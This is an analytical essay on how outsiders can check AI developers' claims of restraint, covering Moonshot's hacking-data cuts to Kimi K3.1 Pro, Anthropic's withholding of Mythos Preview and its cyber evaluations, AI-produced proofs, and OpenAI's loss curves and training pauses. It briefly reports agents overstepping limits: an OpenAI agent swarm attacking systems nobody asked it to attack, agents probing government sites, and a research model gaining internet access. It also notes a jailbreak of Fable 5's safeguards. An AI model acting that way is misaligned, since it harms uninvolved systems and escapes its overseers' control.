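Anthropic's explanation may still be true. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so they might well have held the model back. But they would probably have given the same account in 2023 if they had simply not been ready to launch. CSET's description of the delay as a costly signal is right only if Anthropic could have launched sooner. Messages to investors or minutes of meetings from 2022 could show whether it could, and what its leaders said about the choice at the time. The spring paper shows some of what Anthropic knew but not why it went no further, much as the army report of 1942 does for the German physicists.

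### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing 9.5 points

Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing, changed what its model learned instead of delaying the model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made it available through its apps that day. K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available.

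Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3, its predecessor, with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of task. During post-training, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the model's training exercises. It removed both for the public version and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

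Moonshot then measured the effect on an in-house test. A model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and had three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
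| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made over K3, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Maier calls the result more modest than its framing suggests.

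The effect may be even smaller. The four scores correspond to 7, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21, which would be a strange coincidence unless the test had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the released model solved just two fewer than the version without the cuts. Two equally skilled models, each with a six in seven chance of solving any given task, would show a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in four. So Moonshot may well have removed the material, as it said, without much changing what the model can do.

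### What public weights can and cannot reveal

Outsiders can test the released model without Moonshot's permission. They can run it on their own computers, with their own tests, for as long as they like, and the company cannot swap in a different version. The security firm Irregular had already tested the previous model, Kimi K3, this way. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 substantially more reliable in long hacking exercises than earlier open models.

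Outsiders can test how well the released model hacks, but not how well it would have hacked if Moonshot had not altered the training data, because the company has not released the version that scored 90.5%. An outsider who repeated the in-house test and got 81% would confirm only the released model's score. A model could also score 81% because its makers had no better training material or had never tried to teach it hacking.

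In July, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to exploit (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 did not gain full control of the target through any of them, while the leading American models did so through 20 on average. K3's safeguards did not block the testers, so its failures were not refusals.

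The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested a reason for K3's weakness at hacking. The White House had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. A model that learned from those answers would pick up programming and general knowledge but see few examples of serious attacks. This is only a hypothesis, and it relies on an accusation. If it is right, K3 was weak at hacking because of Anthropic's choice, and Moonshot had withheld nothing. Yet if Moonshot had announced in July that it had removed hacking material from K3 for safety, the test results would have been consistent with that claim.

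Only evidence held by Moonshot can show which of the two histories is true. The most useful evidence is the unreleased version, because an evaluator could run the same tests on it and the public one. Lists of the training material before and after the cuts would show what the company removed. Training logs would show whether the two versions were otherwise trained the same way, which a fair comparison requires. Without that check, a company that wanted to look responsible could give the unreleased version extra training in hacking and present the difference as ability it had withheld.

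Outsiders would need different records to verify why Moonshot cut the model's hacking ability. The company had other reasons for caution, some of them political. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) noted that China had proposed export controls on certain AI hacking tools only a week before the launch. A week is probably too short to retrain and test a model of this size, so the published draft is unlikely to have prompted the cuts, though Moonshot could have heard about it beforehand. The US government was also pressing the company over its alleged use of banned chips. Dated messages ordering the removal would show whether anyone mentioned regulators.

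Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the frontier, and that the released model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If the uncut version was also behind those models, Moonshot's principle did not require any cuts. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was, because they have neither the uncut version nor the in-house test.

### When the reason was published

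OpenAI and Moonshot gave their reasons before they knew what outsiders would find, so outsiders could catch them acting against those reasons. If someone had shown in September 2019 that spammers were using the half-size GPT-2 on a large scale, OpenAI would have had to delay the full model or explain why it was ignoring its own condition. Moonshot published its score and its principle twelve days before its deadline for releasing the weights, so anyone who finds the model well ahead of the best closed ones at hacking can say that Moonshot broke that principle. The principle will also apply to its next open model, if the company meant it to last.

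Anthropic explained its 2022 decision after the fact, so no later event could contradict the explanation. Its suggestion that it preferred not to push the public frontier was easier to test, because it also applied to future releases. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its rivals on most common tests. Either it had changed its mind by then or the preference had never been as firm as it sounded. Its conduct in 2024 cannot show which, and is even weaker evidence of what its leaders were thinking in spring 2022.

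## Outside tests of a model its maker would not release: Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic said about its 2022 decision to withhold Claude, but in 2026 the company gave them more ways to check its claims. While it kept Mythos Preview off the market, Anthropic let a government institute test the model and about fifty organisations use it. It also published cryptographic hashes of evidence it was not yet ready to disclose. Two graduates had been able to rebuild GPT-2, but outsiders had no recipe for rebuilding Mythos Preview, so they depended on the access Anthropic gave them.

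### From the leak to the public release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version widely |
| 26 March | The press reports a leaked draft of the announcement |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access |
| 22 May | Anthropic says that no company has safeguards strong enough for a general release |
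| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public |

Fortune (2026) reported on 23 April that someone outside the programme had gained access to the model despite the restriction. One commentator called this nearly inevitable, because thousands of people at the participating companies could probably use the model.

Anthropic said in its progress report of 22 May that it had not yet released models of this class because it lacked strong safeguards. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. The work on safeguards may have been nearly finished in May, since Anthropic had said in April that it would first try new ones on a less dangerous model. But Anthropic did not say in the May report what test the safeguards would have to pass, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the safeguards had become good enough.

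Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had tested Fable 5 internally and had asked outsiders to try to defeat its safeguards. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), the company believed US officials had ordered it to suspend foreign access in June because they had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. If so, the safeguards were weaker than Anthropic had hoped, though it may have sincerely believed in them.

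Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the delay in October. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February and kept them from general release until stronger safeguards were ready in June. He thought this had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The dates fit the earlier record, but the delay may not have been entirely due to restraint, because Anthropic would have needed some of the 105 days between 24 February and 9 June to test any new model.

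Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, may have required an earlier account of its reasoning. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the policy required the company to publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days of certain kinds of internal use. If the requirement applied from 24 February, the discussion was due on 26 March, the day the leak became public. It would have recorded how Anthropic saw the danger before it announced anything.

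### What the AI Security Institute measured

The most independent tests came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler one, a model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks of this kind, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

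The other kind, called a cyber range, simulates an entire network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

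AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table combines its results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The second range, "Cooling Tower", is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
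| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The simulated networks had no defenders and few defensive tools. The model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

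Other limits may have caused the tests to understate the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt on a range after 100 million tokens, when the model was still improving with more tokens. On "Cooling Tower", the first version got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about how it would handle that equipment.

Three completions in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at "The Last Ones", chance would have put the newer one at least three completions ahead about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" three times, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the improvement.

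The difference between the versions confused the public debate. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, explains that some testers had used an early version, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. People who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were roughly right about the early version. Outsiders can test only the copy of a model that the company gives them, and a company that wanted to hide an ability could supply a weaker copy.

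Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. These links do not make the scores wrong, but only the fourth set, AISI's ranges, has no known link to the company.

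AISI's tests are strong evidence that the capability existed, because AISI wrote the tasks itself and had no commercial interest in the results. AISI tested the model while Anthropic was declining to sell it to the public, so the tests also help establish that the company had something to withhold in the spring, without relying on Amodei's recollection in October. Like other tests of ability, they don't help explain why Anthropic withheld the model.

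This kind of evidence depends on the company's consent. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had not received a later model, Mythos 5.1, for testing before release. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

### Flaws that other people fixed

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in widely used software and reported them to the people who maintain it. When maintainers publish a fix, the public can see that someone outside Anthropic thought the flaw was real. Maintainers know their own code and have no reason to spend time on flaws that don't exist.

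In April there were few such traces, because maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic offered expert judgement instead. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account of the model, reported that contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic was paying these contractors and had sent them the flaws that looked most serious.

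A larger review gave a less favorable result. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity.

The dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports shows even better results, with 88% exact agreement on severity across 1,868 flaws by 2 November. This seems to be because the comparison covers only flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. By May, reviewers had already moved 493 real flaws from the top two severity levels to a lower one, yet the November comparison contains only 57 such cases. Anthropic must have left out most of the others or revised the model's ratings. The May figure is a better guide to how far to trust the model's unchecked claims.

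By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%. No outsider had checked 3,225 of these reports before Anthropic sent them. The 629 fixes are good evidence that Anthropic's models find real flaws. But Anthropic's dashboard combines findings from all its Claude models, so a fix doesn't show that Mythos Preview found the flaw, let alone that an older model would have missed it.

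Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations made public, and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May.

Higher spending could explain much of this. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 spent, an organisation that raises its budget from $10,000 to $100,000 might find ten times as many flaws without a better model. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits, so they could search much harder than before. In the heavily checked code of curl, whose maintainers had already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

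Epoch AI distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to attack a system. It judged that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage at finding them was uncertain. Anthropic's own figures also show that Mythos Preview was better at exploitation. On one set of known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks.

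### Fifteen sealed documents

Anthropic could not publish details of unfixed flaws without helping attackers. It published cryptographic commitments instead, so that it could later prove it had the details in April.

This kind of commitment uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, called its hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Anthropic computed the hash of each secret document and printed it in the April post. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the post. If they match, the document existed in exactly that form when Anthropic printed the hash.

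This works only if nobody can recover the document from its hash or produce two different documents with the same hash. Anthropic used the 224-bit version of SHA-3, a standard hash function. Finding two documents with the same hash by trial and error would take around 2¹¹² attempts, or more than 100 trillion years for a computer making a trillion attempts a second.

Anthropic published hashes of fifteen documents in April. Until it releases the documents, the hashes prove nothing about their contents. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files "could be empty". Publishing the hashes still exposed Anthropic to some risk, because people would notice if it never produced the documents or if they turned out to be worthless.

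An opened commitment would prove that Anthropic had a particular report or piece of attack code by 7 April, but not that Mythos Preview produced it, since a human expert or an older model could have written the same file. It also would not show that the flaw contributed to the decision to restrict the model.

Anthropic promised to open each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software. It did not say in the April post when it had reported each flaw, so outsiders could not work out the exact deadlines. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the deadline was 20 August. All fifteen hashes were still closed on 17 July, which would have broken the promise only for flaws reported before 4 March. It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept the promise since.

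The company has since extended the method. By November, its dashboard listed 7,349 hashes, each for a flaw the company had reported or planned to report. The company also gives a date for each commitment, but notes that the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Only the date a hash first appeared in public can therefore serve as proof.

Anthropic keeps withdrawn commitments on the list and marks them as withdrawn. If a company could quietly delete its failures, it would look more accurate than it was. Similarly, someone who seals one prediction that a team will win and another that it will lose can always appear right by opening only the correct one.

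### Small models and the relevant code

Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE questioned how special Mythos Preview was. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, described giving small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens, found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. On a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, one small model identified the full problem, while another classified the code as secure.

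AISLE had shown the models where to look by isolating the relevant code and explaining its context, whereas Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had searched whole programs. Fort stated this limit himself, but argued that a well-designed search system would pick out the right code anyway.

A reader, Chase Brower, then found a more serious weakness. He gave one of the small models the FreeBSD code after its maintainers had fixed it, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the test with six models, three times each, and published the results on 9 April:

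| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the fixed code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on safe code. Suppose a program has 1,000 pieces of code and one is flawed. A model that always catches the flaw but wrongly flags two thirds of the rest would produce one real finding and 666 false ones. The false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, which looks less like a known flaw than the fixed FreeBSD code did. Even so, recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

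AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes flaws, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the system matters more than the model. But it published the models' full answers, and by its count it had found more than 180 publicly registered flaws since mid-2025 using a range of models. A brief by another critic, flyingpenguin (2026), adds that the security researcher Niels Provos found new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1. Nobody knew of those flaws beforehand, so he could not have given the models the answer.

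None of this shows that Mythos Preview lacked the skills Anthropic described. Fort accepted that the results were real and thought the model stood out in the more inventive parts of writing attacks. The dispute is about how much Anthropic withheld, because if attackers could already find flaws with cheap public models, withholding Mythos Preview denied them less than the April announcement implied.

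Mythos's lead in exploiting flaws seems to have lasted about half a year. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at this task. That length of time is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead, and at the short end of the six to eighteen months that Anthropic's head of testing had predicted.

### Danger, chips or publicity

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) finds no reason to think the model is unique, but calls Anthropic's decision to hold it back "evidence of seriousness". That evidence is weaker if Anthropic lacked the chips to sell the model widely.

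Anthropic was short of computing power that spring. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and The Information reported that its products had become less reliable because server capacity was not keeping up. Fortune (2026) described a series of outages and new limits on use at busy times. But Anthropic traced one source of complaints, a drop in its coding tool's performance, to three engineering mistakes.

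*Release tension*, an article on the commercial reasons for restricting AI models, noted that Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus 4.6. The price suggests that the model took an unusual amount of computing power to run. By keeping it restricted, the company could add customers only when it had the capacity to serve them.

Project Glasswing was small enough to fit this explanation. Its $100 million in credits equalled about two days of Anthropic's sales, which were running at $19 billion a year. Anthropic could have supported the programme even if it had far too few chips for a general release.

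The events of June also fit. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios, while Mythos Preview had cost five times as much. The lower price suggests that Anthropic had made the model more efficient, as promised in the leaked draft, though it could also have cut the price without cutting its costs. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* repeats a theory that large new deals for computing power made the June release possible. To test this, outsiders would need to know when the new chips came into use, because a company can sign such a deal long before it gets the chips.

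Anthropic has said that its motive was purely safety, and its later conduct somewhat supports this. It launched Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions on hacking. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone but kept Mythos 5 for approved users. A shortage of chips cannot easily explain that difference, because both use the same underlying model and so probably need about the same computing power to answer a question. In October Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals, but they still had to apply and qualify for one of three levels of access.

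The safeguards also cost the company some business. Penn told Axios that the safeguards were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would pass some legitimate scientific and security work to a weaker model. A company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to accept this, unless it feared lawsuits or the government. But Anthropic chose these safeguards in June, after it had had months to consider its reputation, so they are only indirect evidence of the reasons for its April decision.

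Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive because a company seeking it would have acted the same way. Publicity would also have helped with the share listing that Anthropic filed for shortly before the June release. *Release tension* adds that restricting the best models gives their makers more power over the companies that build products on them.

The two explanations differ only in what they imply Anthropic would have done in other circumstances. If danger was decisive, the company would have refused a general release in April even with twice as many chips. If the chip shortage was decisive, it would have refused even if the model had been poor at hacking. Both may be true, in which case either reason alone would have been enough.

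Outsiders have seen only the leaked draft, but records from February to April could show which was the case. Forecasts of computing capacity would show whether a general release was possible and, if not, when Anthropic expected it to be. A list of required safeguards from before the announcement would show whether the company had set a condition that more chips could not satisfy. Plans for the share listing might show whether anyone had timed the restriction or the release to suit investors.

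## What unreleased models and paused training leave in public view

AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. Outsiders get no access to most internal models, but they can sometimes see what a model has produced or figures its developer recorded during training. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published both kinds of evidence and announced that they had paused some training. Outsiders can check the mathematics the models produced much more easily than the training figures or the pauses.

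### Proofs without the model

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026), the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day.

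Alpöge published millions of lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Sceptics therefore don't need to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. They only need to confirm that the statement proved is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms of mathematics.

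OpenAI's internal models have produced similar results. On 24 November the company released solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts called them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The model found an efficient method for linear programming, which covers problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs. The number of arithmetic steps in this method does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron, and the disproof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

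Ten days later OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes the "exotic" spheres that the papers construct, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has confirmed this main result too.

Such proofs are better evidence of ability than a test score. A model can pass a test because the answers were in its training data, but nobody had these proofs to copy. An outsider can therefore be almost certain that the company was able to produce the proof by the day it published it. The company may have been able to do so earlier. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) quotes Alpöge calling the timing of his announcement "horrible" but saying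 that he "could not live if I waited even longer".

A published result also sets only a lower limit on what a model can do, and even the developer may not know how much more the model is capable of. In August, an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof about three months later. He may have used quite different techniques, but anyone who judged Claude's limits from the August paper would have set them far too low.

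### What the proofs leave out

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not how much of the work the model did. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, said he had discovered the proof "working with Claude". The Lean code would be the same whether he had supplied the main ideas or only typed in the question. For the August result, Anthropic said that a staff member began by telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It also published the model's paper, and two outside experts checked the mathematics, but the account of how little help Claude had is still Anthropic's own.

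In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that accusations about credit from Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had somewhat overshadowed the result. Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge, and he published his complaint with a hastily finished version of their own results. Even when no one disputes the mathematics, settling a dispute over credit takes dated messages and drafts, because a finished proof doesn't record where its ideas came from.

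Outsiders also don't know how many attempts the companies made. Suppose a model finds a certain proof once in every 1,000 attempts. A company that runs 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once, and it needs to publish only that success. A customer who tried once would almost certainly fail. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview were more informative here because AISI also reported the failed attempts.

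At $500 each, the 3,000 attempts would cost $1.5 million. A company might pay that for a famous theorem, but few customers would pay it for an answer. A model that needs that much computing power to do its best work might stay off the market for that reason alone.

A theorem also reveals little about a model's other skills. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program such as Lean can check answers automatically, while much other work has no such checker. If a company says its model is too dangerous to release because it can attack computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon, the model's proofs make the claim somewhat more plausible by showing that the model is powerful, but outsiders would still need tests of the dangerous skill itself to confirm it.

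Alpöge announced the proof a day after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Announcing it a week earlier would have done more to raise the offering price, so the timing is weak evidence against a publicity plan. Still, the results are good publicity for Anthropic whenever they are announced, because they show that its unreleased model can solve famous problems.

### OpenAI's record of its own progress

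Two days before it released the optimisation results, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

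Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in the test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

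Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and n is the number of tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, the three terms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is about 1.07. A perfect model would score zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and it converts back into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric average) for the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's figures, from which the last column follows:

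| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at how fast the loss had fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate, but takes less than eight months at the later one. The fit excludes the unreleased model, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

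The reason for the acceleration is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the recent rate may not last. The slow period before 2026 is also a reason for caution about claims of restraint. If a company said years later that it had deliberately held its models back during such a period, its loss figures would not show whether it had instead tried and failed to improve them.

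### What outsiders must take on trust

Nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate these figures from public material. The test text comes from the company's private code, and the loss was measured on the base models, before further training turned them into products. Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI measured every model the same way, that none of the test text was in the training data, and that the company left out no models that would have broken the trend.

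Published figures can mislead even when they are reported honestly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. A model with an average loss of 0.9 per token on a 100-token passage has a total loss of 90. If another model predicts the passage equally well overall but divides it into 90 longer tokens, its total is also 90 but its average is 1.0, so it looks worse only because its tokens are longer. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

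Other measures of progress are inconclusive. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of AI capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break in their trends. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output when they work on a problem.

Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect large gains in ability because it covers only the first stage of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models with similar pretraining losses. On a measure of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked.

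There is still some reason to believe the figures. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", which is a disadvantage in a close race. But a steep curve also impresses investors, so publishing the figures, like announcing Mythos Preview in April, may have done the developer at least as much good as harm.

The publication put pressure on other developers. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to release their own figures, or in Anthropic's case to explain why loss was a poor measure. Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presenting it as a response in kind to OpenAI's. This somewhat resembles Grossman's example of apple sellers, who have to label their boxes once buyers start to wonder about the unlabelled ones.

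Pachocki also wanted to give companies a way to agree on restraint. He proposed common limits, based partly on loss, that no company would cross until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it for a limit. As Lorica summarises them, companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. A company could then keep to the limit while its models became much more capable.

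### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI had by then stopped some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to release, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical. It also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

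Outsiders could check part of this explanation. The incident had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR published an investigation of it on 26 August, so OpenAI did not invent the danger to justify the pause. Outsiders had no comparable way to check whether the training had stopped.

The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause was not public at first. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) placed the decision hours after a company disclosure on 25 September, when, by OpenAI's later account, the pause was already five days old. Reporters who follow the company closely had apparently seen no sign that its most important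 work had stopped.

Outsiders probably could not have detected OpenAI's 11-day pause. The company's products stayed on sale, and its data centres still had customers to serve. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw, so the pause might have delayed a new model by about a tenth of the usual time. Outsiders could not have recognised such a delay without knowing the original schedule. The loss figures would not have helped either, because OpenAI gave its main figures to the nearest 0.01, and at the rate METR calculated for 2026, the loss falls by only about 0.005 in 11 days.

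A shortage of computing power could also explain a pause, since chips that are not training a model can serve paying customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of Astra. Around the same time, Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with his staff and hoped rival companies would join.

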